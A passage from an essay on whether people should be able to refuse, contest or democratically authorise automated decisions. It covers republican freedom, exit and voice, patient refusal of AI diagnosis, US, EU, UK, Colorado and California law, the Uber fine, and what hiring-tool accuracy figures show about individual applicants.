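Consent protects a person's control over which powers she is subject to. An audit can't give an applicant that control, because consenting is something she must do herself, whatever the auditor finds out about the software. The audit can give her some of the information she would need to agree.

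### Freedom from unchecked power

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her choices, whether or not they use it. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave lives well only as long as the master stays kind.

If a benefits office with excellent software could replace it with a worse product, and no claimant could find out or object, claimants would depend on the office's goodwill. Last year's audit wouldn't change this, because it only records how well the office behaved in the past.

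However, audits can do more for Pettit's kind of freedom than for consent. He objects to power that nobody checks. If an independent body can inspect the software at any time, publish what it finds and order the office to switch the system off, the office can no longer act as it likes. The claimants also need some control over the inspectors. If the office picks and pays the auditor, and no claimant can trigger an inspection, claimants depend on the goodwill of both the office and the auditor.

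This freedom, which Pettit calls non-domination, therefore doesn't strictly require an individual right to refuse. An opt-out lets one claimant escape the software but doesn't change the office's power over everyone else. The case for refusal is strongest where no outside check exists. California's hiring exception removes the opt-out under a condition that nobody has to verify, so an applicant there has neither an opt-out nor an outside check.

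### Exit as a discipline on institutions

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Leaving harms the organisation and alerts it to a problem, even if nobody explains what the problem is.

An opt-out can work similarly. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and spends half an hour, at $40 an hour, on each applicant who refuses its software. If 300 people refuse, this costs $6,000. If news spreads that the software marks down regional accents and 3,000 refuse, it costs $60,000, and the employer has a reason to investigate at once. An auditor finds only the faults it tests for, while applicants may notice something nobody thought to test. They may also be reacting to a false rumour, which would cost the employer just as much.

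Hirschman warned that people's ability to leave a service (exit) can weaken complaints about it (voice). The Nigerian railways stayed bad, he argued, partly because customers could switch to lorries. The government covered the railways' losses, so losing business did them little harm, and the customers who left were the ones who would have complained most effectively. If the best-informed benefits claimants all moved to human caseworkers, the claimants still assessed by software would be less able to protest when it fails.

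Exit protects the quality of the institution, so an audit could replace it if the audit caught faults as quickly and the deployer had to fix them. Exit is therefore a weaker basis for an individual right than consent is. It requires enough refusals to get the deployer's attention, but it doesn't entitle any particular person to refuse.

### Ploug and Holm on refusing an AI diagnosis

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have made the most developed argument for refusal in a specific field. They defend a patient's right to have physicians make the diagnosis and plan the treatment without AI, but not a right to avoid every machine that contains AI. Their reasons include the physician's role in helping patients act on their own values, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and what widespread use of them might do to society.

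In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) base the right mainly on the last of these. They write that refusal protects "the citizen as a political actor". A patient might accept that the software reads scans better than her doctor and still refuse it because she fears that hospitals will end up with no doctors who can read scans, a concern that better accuracy figures wouldn't address.

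They limit the right to concerns that are rational and meet the standard of public reason, meaning roughly that people with other worldviews could accept the grounds. This is hard to apply because a hospital would have to assess a patient's politics before honouring her refusal, although it lets competent adults refuse surgery for any reason. It would be simpler to base the right on the patient's autonomy, because then nobody would have to inspect her reasons.

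Ploug and Holm also give three reasons why refusal may not protect patients well. A patient who refuses avoids an error without correcting it and loses whatever benefit the system offers. As that benefit grows, people may also stop refusing, much as they now sign consent forms out of habit.

They therefore propose a right to a second opinion, possibly from another AI system. The second system has to be independent, because a fixed model that receives the same data will repeat the same mistake. They cite a widely used American algorithm whose racial bias kept many black patients out of a programme of extra care. Correcting it would have raised black patients' share of enrolment from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient who refused to let the algorithm score her might still have missed the programme, but a sound second opinion could have got her in.

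Holm and Ploug still support a right to refuse. Holm (2024) lists a right to "human only" care in his slides, next to the right to a second opinion. In 2025 Ploug and his co-authors also called for rights to an explanation and to give or withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*.

Ploug and Holm argue against relying on regulatory approval alone because regulators assess risk across a population. A regulator can reasonably approve software that performs as well as the average physician, even though it will misdiagnose some patients. Regulators also can't fully predict before launch how doctors will behave later, when some may trust the output too much and lose their own skills. Ploug and Holm still think such regulation is necessary, because patients can't fully protect themselves.

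Patients may also disagree about which errors are worse. Suppose a program misses 5% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, while a doctor misses 8% and raises a false alarm for 3%. Both might pass an audit that measured these rates, but the choice between them would still depend on the patient. One who dreads a missed cancer would choose the program, and one who has already had two needless biopsies might choose the doctor.

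Current law gives patients little power to refuse AI decisions. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (2024) finds no explicit patient right against automated medical decisions in European Union or Council of Europe law. In Britain, patients can refuse treatment because they distrust the AI behind it, but *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (2023) concludes that it is less clear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their samples.

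In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) draw a distinction that applies well beyond medicine. A patient who wants the hospital to keep her records out of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, makes a negative claim, meaning that she asks the hospital not to do something. A patient who wants a complete service without AI makes a positive claim on staff time and money. Temsah and colleagues consider the negative claim stronger and compare it to a patient's interest in knowing whether a trainee will take part in her operation.

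For a job applicant, the two claims are hard to separate. "Don't score my face" is a negative claim, but if the employer agrees and has no other way to consider her, she loses her chance at the job. Her refusal is useful to her only if someone also meets the positive claim.

### Information, alternatives and the poor

Stone and Mittelstadt themselves raise the main difficulty, which is that consent to automated decisions is often neither informed nor voluntary. Valid consent must be both, and voluntariness, a condition they take partly from Simmons, requires reasonable alternatives. Companies keep their systems secret, so people may not know that one is being used to judge them, and some people will be unable or unwilling to follow even a good explanation.

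People can lack alternatives in several ways. A defendant faces one court with one risk tool. In some industries, every provider uses similar software. A school without algorithmic admissions may exist but be too far away to attend. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimise low-stakes systems. This is a serious problem for consent theory, because people most want to refuse when the stakes are high.

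Defenders of refusal can reply that people need to know less to refuse a system than to authorise it. Someone who refuses only keeps the method of judgement that would otherwise have applied to her, without taking on the system's consequences as she would by authorising it.

The reply is partly right. In the earlier example of human and software screening, a qualified applicant who refuses the software without knowing the error rates raises her risk of wrongful rejection from 12% to 20%. Her refusal is unwise but still valid, like a patient's refusal of a good drug. But she can't refuse software she doesn't know about, so a veto requires at least a notice.

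But a veto achieves less than consent would. If 30 of 1,000 applicants opt out, the employer learns what those 30 want, but it hasn't gained the agreement of the other 970 unless something like Simmons's boardroom conditions holds. A right to refuse protects the people who use it, but it doesn't make the system legitimate for everyone else. People can accept this and still defend refusal as a limit on power, but they can't then base the whole system's legitimacy on consent.

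A veto needs alternatives at least as much as consent does. Under *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026), a right to refuse is meaningful only if there is a reasonable alternative. Respondents to a small pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, doubted that such alternatives would last. One asked what would happen once AI normally reported scans and humans had become "deskilled or not available". Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, describes a similar problem with phones. People can turn off location tracking in one app while a ride-hailing app keeps recording their location, and giving up the phone means losing touch with their community.

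Poor people have the fewest alternatives. Stone and Mittelstadt warn that if legitimacy depends on consent, poor and marginalised people are more likely to live under illegitimate systems. More people may in fact hold unjustified power over the poor, so this is not obviously a flaw in the theory. In practice, though, a right to refuse may be of little use to them. If software pays a benefit in two days and a caseworker takes three weeks, a claimant whose rent is due on Friday can't choose the caseworker, though one with savings could.

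A legal duty to offer a human alternative within the same organisation would help, because the claimant wouldn't have to find another provider. The alternative has to be quick enough for her to use, and that costs money. A benefits office with 50 caseworkers that reserves ten for people who opt out has ten fewer to hear appeals. Still, abolishing the opt-out would help the claimant with rent due on Friday only if the office spent the savings on people like her.

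### The federal human alternative, 2022 to 2025

The United States government briefly tried to provide such an alternative. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (October 2022) proposed that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate". Its fuller chapter on the subject, *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback*, added that they should not be disadvantaged for doing so. The chapter also argued that human help is still necessary after testing, since even a rigorously tested system will fail in some situations.

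One of its examples was Colorado's unemployment system, which required applicants to verify their identity with a smartphone. Applicants could not readily turn to a person instead, and many lost access to benefits. They needed another way to verify their identity, though they did not object to automation in principle.

The Blueprint was not binding, and The Hill's *White House releases 'AI Bill of Rights' blueprint* reported at the time that it had no enforcement mechanism. But *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) says it led directly to binding rules for federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how the executive branch runs, issued those rules in March 2024. Friedler worked on both the Blueprint and the rules.

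OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies, where practicable, to give people a convenient way to opt out of AI that affected their rights in favor of a human alternative. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply. They didn't have to offer this option for AI they used only to detect fraud, deal with cybersecurity incidents or conduct criminal investigations.

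The memo also required agencies to test such systems in realistic conditions and to have the results reviewed by officials who had not helped develop the systems. An agency whose system passed still had to meet the opt-out requirement, tell people about adverse decisions and, where practicable, offer a human appeal. California's hiring rule, by contrast, lets a system that works take the place of the opt-out.

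OMB allowed one exchange that looks more like California's. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the opt-out by showing that the human alternative would be less fair, for instance because human officials treated protected groups worse, or that an opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency. The hardship ground could have covered many cases. The fairness ground required the officer to compare the software with the humans who would otherwise decide, so showing that the software worked was not enough.

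The Trump administration replaced the memo on 3 April 2025. Friedler and Selbst stress that much of the structure survived. Agencies must still follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI or stop using it. They consider the biggest changes to be a more explicit focus on managing risk and a lower priority for bias and equity.

The general duty to offer an opt-out is gone. People harmed by a high-impact system can instead appeal to a human reviewer, as Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* explains. Agencies had a year to document that they follow the new practices.

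OMB's 2025 memo keeps a weaker form of choice for pilot programmes. It exempts small, short pilots from the minimum practices if, among other conditions, people can opt in and out "when possible". A federal agency may therefore have to offer a choice during a pilot, but can withdraw it once the system is in regular use and subject to the required tests.

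## The case for appeal and democratic approval in place of refusal

When the federal government dropped its general opt-out in 2025, it kept the option to appeal to a human. Some people who worry about automated decisions would call that the right choice. An opt-out makes people choose before they know what the system will decide about them, and an audit describes how the system treats people in general. On this view, people need a way to challenge the decision they received, and the public should have a say in whether to use the system at all.

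Appeal and democratic approval are separate demands, because a claimant can win her appeal against a system that no public body approved, and a city council can approve a system that wrongly rejects her claim.

### Kaminski and Urban on contesting a decision

The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to contest AI decisions, including those by private companies. They complain that American proposals focus on audits and impact assessments, which manage the risks of a whole system, and mostly ignore due process for individuals. European law combines system-wide risk management with individual due process. Urban chaired the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency when it adopted its rules, which let a business offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out.

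Suppose a benefits agency's software decides 50,000 claims a year, and an audit correctly finds that 2% of the decisions are wrong. That makes 1,000 wrong decisions, but an auditor who checked a sample of 500 files has identified only about ten of them. A claimant who knows she lost her job in March can identify the mistake if the software recorded the date as May.

How much this helps her depends on the details of the procedure. Kaminski and Urban compare existing schemes in other fields. Under the American law on credit card billing, a cardholder who disputes a charge in time can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the law lists what counts as a billing error. Under American copyright law, a platform usually takes material down when a copyright holder complains, and the burden is then on the person who posted it to argue for putting it back. Under Europe's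 "right to be forgotten", someone asks a search engine to remove a link from the results for her name, and the company weighs her privacy against the public's interest in finding the page.

A hiring appeal resembles the less attractive parts of these schemes. The applicant stays rejected while the employer reconsiders, and the employer judges its own decision. There is also no list of what counts as an error. An employer doesn't owe anyone a job, so a reviewer can read the applicant's complaint carefully and confirm the rejection without breaking any rule. The right to contest is much stronger where the law specifies what a person is owed, as it does for unemployment benefit.

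Kaminski and Urban acknowledge that people who trust machines too much may be biased against anyone who challenges a machine's decision. They also acknowledge that appeals may use up part of the savings that led the organisation to automate, and that nobody can contest a decision without knowing that a machine was involved.

### Consent that continues after the decision

An applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs to know the reasons for it. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that the right to those reasons follows from consent itself.

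Kim and Routledge reject the common claim that informed consent is dead because nobody can foresee what a company will do with their data. They say this claim treats consent as a transaction that is complete once the person agrees. They see it as an incomplete transaction, in which she agrees without knowing everything and needs some assurance that she can trust the company with the rest. They argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards gives her that assurance in a way nothing else does, so a right to an explanation is already part of what consent is for.

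A company can explain how its system works in general before a decision, but it can explain why the system reached a particular result only afterwards. Kim and Routledge divide explanations after the fact into two moral kinds. A remedial explanation helps someone harmed by the system seek redress, while an updating explanation helps people decide whether to opt out from now on. The second kind supports refusal as much as appeal, because an applicant who learns that her first application failed because of voice analysis can try to avoid it in the next.

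Kim and Routledge's main example is the Apple Card. When David and Jamie Hansson applied in 2019, he received a credit limit 20 times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. Customer service attributed the difference to the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, said that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. Kim and Routledge think this kind of general statement is inadequate and that the company should have told her which features of her data produced the result. New York's financial regulator later investigated the bank's lending and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. A good audit provides roughly that kind of finding, but it did not explain why her limit was so low.

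The weak point is the claim that only explanation can serve this purpose. A company can give a plausible but false explanation that a customer usually can't check, whereas an independent auditor with access to the system sometimes can. The argument also assumes consent, which an applicant who can't avoid interview software arguably hasn't given. She may well deserve an explanation, but it would have to be for another reason, such as fairness or her need to appeal.

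### Public reason

Even a full explanation does not settle whether the reasons are good enough. If a lender tells a borrower that it marked her down for typing her name in capital letters, because people who do so default slightly more often, she knows why it did so. An auditor can confirm that the pattern is real. She may believe the auditor and still ask why the pattern should count against her.

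Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, addresses this problem in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). He applies public reason, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls, to deployers, whereas Ploug and Holm apply it to patients who refuse AI. Binns points out that every automated system contains assumptions about what counts as evidence and which outcomes matter, and that the people subject to its decisions may not share them. The deployer should be able to defend those assumptions on grounds that people with other worldviews could accept. An audit rarely checks for such a defense, since the auditor usually takes the criteria as given and measures the system against them.

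Public reason easily rules out some justifications. A welfare office, for example, can't defend a system on the ground that unmarried mothers are sinful. But the lender will say that it is trying to predict who repays, which people of any religion can understand as a reason. The borrower and the lender still disagree about whether mere correlation is an acceptable basis for treating someone worse.

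Suppose an agency has to choose between two programs. The first wrongly rejects 10% of qualified claimants in each of two ethnic groups. The second wrongly rejects 6% of the majority and 9% of the minority. Both groups fare better on average under the second program, but its errors are unequal. Reasonable people could defend either choice on nonsectarian grounds, so public reason permits both. Stone and Mittelstadt similarly think public reason has a part to play but is unlikely to answer many of the questions that automated decisions raise.

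### Democratic authorisation

When people's shared reasons don't settle a question, they can vote on it. Somebody has to decide whether a 9% error rate is tolerable and whether distributing errors equally matters more than reducing their number. Auditors and vendors have no particular right to make these decisions for everyone else, and a legislature or an elected council has a much better claim.

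In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a political community must be able to determine whether those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. The public can't determine this if officials rely on a system that nobody can explain. Officials therefore owe an explanation to the community as well as to the person whose claim failed, even if she has no complaint. A confidential audit, however thorough, doesn't meet this duty, because citizens can't judge how officials use their power from a report that only the deployer reads.

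Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation, but not about consent. They don't recommend it everywhere, since the right method depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the process would be. A public vote seems quite reasonable for software that influences who stays in jail before trial, though holding one on every employer's résumé filter would be absurd.

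Stone and Mittelstadt also answer the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that AI creates no new need for approval when institutions that already coerce people use it. On this view, a court that may already detain defendants needs no fresh permission to use a risk score. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that approval covers a relationship between particular parties. If a new party gains power over defendants, or the court's own power changes, nobody has approved the new arrangement. They raise the same concern about the British government's trial of a ChatGPT-based chatbot that answered questions about public services. The trial may have made those services easier to use, but it also gave OpenAI some control over how citizens reach their government.

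A lack of protest doesn't count as approval. Stone and Mittelstadt note that people become less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life, and that automated systems look objective and are often secret. Polls that show people are comfortable with a system may therefore be weak evidence that they approve of it.

Some cities have tried actual democratic approval. In 2019 San Francisco began requiring its elected Board of Supervisors to approve city departments' surveillance technology, and it banned those departments from using facial recognition. Stone and Mittelstadt stress that abolition must be an option, since a process in which approval is the only possible outcome hardly counts as authorisation.

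California's hiring exception is awkward for this theory. An agency that voters created adopted it after public comment. If that is democratic approval, then the public has approved a rule that gives applicants neither an opt-out nor an appeal. A supporter of the theory can answer that Californians approved a general rule without learning how any particular product performs, and that this fails Lazar's test. That answer is persuasive, but it sets a demanding standard, because most democratic control works through general rules and agencies, and few legislatures have time to examine products one by one.

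### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the best-known law in this area, began as something closer to a right to refuse. It has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from judging human behaviour solely by automated processing.

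The regulation's examples of significant effects include automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The EU's top court has extended the article to some credit scores. In guidelines first adopted in 2017, European regulators wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token review". They also interpreted the article as a prohibition, so people are protected without having to object.

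There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

Article 22 therefore contains both approaches. A person can refuse beforehand when an organisation relies on consent, but can only appeal when it relies on a contract. In their guidelines, the regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist, which resembles California's point about same-day hiring. But the European applicant could demand that a human look at her rejection, while the Californian one could not.

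In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

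CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's driver suspensions counted as automated because no human took part in them. The Dutch decision, quoted in The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026), finds a violation of "the right not to be subject to automated decision-making that has significant consequences". Uber could not have answered this finding by proving that its fraud software was accurate, but a company in California could answer an applicant's opt-out request with that kind of claim.

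Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026), reports that the company strongly disagrees with the decision and says its policies include human reviews. Any final ruling will come late for the drivers. A French human rights group complained on behalf of 171 of them in 2020, so they waited six years for a fine that does not compensate them.

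### Europe and Britain loosen the rule

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would turn the individual right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The proposal would also make clear that an organisation may leave a decision to software even when a human could have made it.

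That clarification matters most for the contract exception. At present, someone can argue that automation wasn't necessary because the company had staff who could have read her file. Under the proposal, this argument would fail. The proposal's text was still unsettled when the Dutch authority fined Uber.

Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, except where sensitive data is involved. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

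A British employer no longer has to show that a contract, a law or the applicant's consent allows it to rely on interview software alone. The applicant loses most of the protections that applied before the decision but keeps those that apply afterward. She doesn't gain an audit in return, because the employer owes her the remaining safeguards whether or not anyone has tested the software.

### Colorado and California

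Colorado has made a similar choice. In 2024 it passed a broad AI act that required deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that Governor Polis signed the act's replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Senators had introduced the bill only 13 days earlier, and it passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6.

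The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and covers jobs, schooling, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care providers. It is broader than Article 22 or the California privacy rules in that it covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. An employer is therefore still covered if a recruiter reads an applicant's file but relies partly on the software's score.

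Before the decision, people get only a notice, which can be a prominent link near the point where they apply. They have no right to opt out. If the decision goes against them, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the system's role in it. People can then ask for the product's name, its developer and the sources of their data.

They can also correct factual errors, but this right excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Suppose a landlord's software gives a tenant a low score because it has attached someone else's eviction to her name. She can have the eviction corrected. If all the facts are right and the score is still unreasonably low, she has nothing to correct and has to ask for a human review.

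The law sets a demanding standard for that review. The reviewer needs training, the power to override the decision, and enough information to understand what the system's output means. The reviewer must also look at the relevant evidence and may not simply default to the output. But the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 1,000 rejected applicants ask an employer for reviews that take half an hour each, at $40 an hour, the reviews will cost $20,000. An employer that bought the software to avoid paying people to read applications will be tempted to call that unreasonable. The state's attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules that clarify the requirement.

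Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work in the budget year that includes the law's first six months, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee. A person who doesn't get her review can't sue under this law, though she can still sue for discrimination under older laws.

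California took a different approach for people who already have jobs. Its SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). In October 2025, Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill that also covered hiring and promotion. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even the most innocuous tools.

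California's new No Robo Bosses Act bars employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). If an employer relies mainly on software, a human has to review the case. The employer must also give workers notices and access to data. These duties begin on 1 July 2027 (CDF Labor Law, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger*, 2026). According to an analysis by California Legislature staff, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to investigate independently, using sources such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer couldn't corroborate the software's output, the employer couldn't use it.

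If the software flags a warehouse worker for dismissal, the worker should therefore get a human check without asking for one. The new law gives no protection to a person applying for the same job, who remains subject to the hiring exception.

| Law | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Ban on significant decisions by software alone, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows them | Human intervention and a right to contest, under the contract and consent exceptions |
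| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Few limits, except for sensitive data | Information, human intervention and a right to contest |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice, but no opt-out | Explanation, correction of facts but not scores, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| California, SB 947 (dismissal and discipline only) | No sole reliance on software, and human review where the employer relies mainly on it | Notice and access to data |

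None of these laws requires a public body to approve a particular system before a company uses it. Legislators have adopted the appeal part of the third position but largely left out democratic approval, apart from their own votes for the rules.

### Appeals come late and depend on the person

Critics can point out that appeals come only after the harm, and that the person harmed has to do the work of appealing. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention. Suppose software wrongly rejects 1,000 people and 600 of them know they can appeal. If one in ten of those 600 appeals and reviewers reverse half of the decisions, only 30 of the 1,000 get the right result.

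An opt-out has the same weakness, though, and people have to use it before they have any sign that something is wrong. The objection better supports protections that work without anyone asking, such as Article 22's ban, the human check in SB 947, or a good audit that leads the deployer to fix its system for everyone.

Timing is easier to fix in some settings than in others. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits. If 100 claimants appeal and each keeps receiving $300 a week for the four weeks it takes to hear the case, the state pays out $120,000. If 60 of them win, $48,000 of that went to the 40 who weren't entitled to it, which seems a fair price for not leaving the 60 without money for a month. Similarly, a driver facing suspension could keep working while someone reviews a complaint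 about low ratings, though probably not while someone investigates an alleged assault. Hiring is harder, because the employer would have to hold the job open while another candidate waits for it.

It also matters who hears the appeal. Australia passed a law in 2024 that lets gig workers challenge unfair deactivation before the national workplace tribunal, and dozens of drivers have done so. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* describes one case, in which Uber Eats removed a delivery rider whose customer rating fell below 85%. Employees had handled his case, but the tribunal found that they had focused on the automated rating and had not considered his side. It called this "illogical and arbitrary" and ordered the company to take him back. If he had only had a right to internal review,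 his appeal would have stayed with the employees who had not considered his side.

Successful appeals can also help people who never appealed. If 25 of the 30 applicants who won had been confused with someone who had a criminal record, the fault is probably in how the software matches names, and the deployer could search the other 970 files for the same mistake. Colorado's law doesn't require this search, so an appeal may fix only one case while the software keeps making the same error.

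### Majorities that approve a harmful system

The democratic half of the position has the older problem that a majority can approve something that harms a minority. Suppose a town of 10,000 voters considers software that would decide benefit claims in two days instead of three weeks. It would work well for 9,000 of them, but the other 1,000 speak with an accent that the telephone system often misinterprets, so the software would wrongly refuse many of their claims. If people vote in their own interest, they will approve the software by nine to one.

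Supporters of democratic authorisation don't have to accept this result. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a democratic assembly has authority because it treats citizens publicly as equals, so it loses that authority when it decides to treat some of them as less than equal. On this account the 9,000 have no right to impose the software on the 1,000, at least until someone fixes it or gives them an equally good alternative. Discrimination law partly enforces this limit. Colorado's act, for instance, leaves existing discrimination claims in place and voids contracts that would shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto its business partner.

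An audit is especially useful here because the town may not know that the software fails one group until someone measures it. After the audit, the majority could no longer claim that it didn't know, though it could still vote the same way.

These protections work best for groups that people already recognise. A model can also misjudge people who have nothing else in common, such as applicants with several short jobs and a gap in their records. Many of them will never learn that they belong to such a group, and they have no organisation to speak for them at a council meeting, so democratic approval does very little for them. Discrimination law mostly doesn't cover them either. An appeal helps those who think to bring one, and an opt-out would help those who suspect in advance that software will misread an unusual career.

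## What a passed test shows about the person being judged

Software rejects an applicant with several short jobs and a gap in her record, and she learns that it had passed an independent test. The testers were honest and their figures are correct, but she still doesn't know whether the software was right about her, and the figures may help her less than she expects.

### What the software is supposed to predict

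A tool can only "work as intended" relative to somebody's purpose, and California lets the business choose that purpose. But even an employer that wants able staff can't measure ability directly, so it has to choose something it can measure and hope that it correlates with ability.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of such stand-ins: sales figures for sales staff, one-year retention for flight attendants and client ratings for tutors. A salesperson can sell a lot while being rude to customers, and students' ratings of their teachers are well known to be biased.

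An employer might test its hiring software against its managers' past ratings. Suppose the managers rate workers with a foreign accent half a point lower than equally good colleagues, on a five-point scale, and the software predicts those ratings perfectly. If the pass mark is 4.0, an applicant with a foreign accent whose work would deserve a 4.3 gets a 3.8 and is rejected. An auditor who compares the predictions with the ratings will find no errors.

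The vendor pymetrics assesses job applicants with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that pymetrics trained each model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people already in the job from random profiles in its database. The score therefore measures how much an applicant plays like the current staff. That is a useful clue if their style of play is part of what makes them good at the job. But if a former manager liked hiring cautious people, the model may have learned to give cautious play higher scores.

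Better targets are possible but take work. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Counting everyone who returns to prison as a reoffender would be misleading, because courts are slow and some people return for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Arrests are also a flawed measure, because an arrest isn't a conviction and arrest rates often differ between groups. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a labelling program and revised it until its labels fully matched those of specialists.

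The people in the test also have to resemble the people the tool will judge. Epic, a health technology company, claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues recount that hundreds of American hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study put its AUC at 0.63.

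### Ten thousand applicants

Even with a sound target and a representative test, an average is weak evidence about one person. Of 10,000 applicants for a job, 2,000 can do it well. The employer's tool passes 80% of the able applicants and 20% of the rest.

| | Passes | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 1,600 | 400 |
| Not able | 1,600 | 6,400 |

The tool is right about 8,000 people, or 80%, which is the same accuracy as rejecting everybody. It is still useful to the employer, because half of the people it passes are able, compared with a fifth of all applicants.

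Only about 6% of the 6,800 people the tool rejected are able, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a rejected applicant should guess that the tool was right. But the tool rejected one in five of the able applicants, or 400 people, and an applicant who has done the same job well for ten years has good reason to think she is one of them. Her evidence doesn't conflict with the test results, because the testers never looked at it.

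She also does not have an 80% chance of success each time she applies. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same data, she will fail every time until her data changes.

The imaginary tool's AUC of 0.80 is near the top of the range that Wang and colleagues cite for the hiring vendor HireVue, which runs from 0.68 to 0.81 depending on the industry. A tool that passed 68% of able applicants and rejected 68% of the others would have an AUC of 0.68, and it would turn away 640 able people.

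A real employer couldn't fill in the right-hand column of the table, because it never sees rejected applicants do the job. To estimate how many of them are able, it would have to hire some at random and watch how they did. If it hired 100, about six would turn out to be able. Few employers would pay for that experiment, so most tests of hiring tools can't measure the error that matters most to applicants, which is rejecting people who are able.

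### Equally accurate tools that reject different people

A second tool could have the same accuracy figures and reject a different 400 able people. The results of 800 able applicants would then depend on which tool the employer bought. If the two tools' errors were unrelated, about 80 able applicants would fail both and about 640 would fail only one. The usual accuracy figures would be the same in either case.

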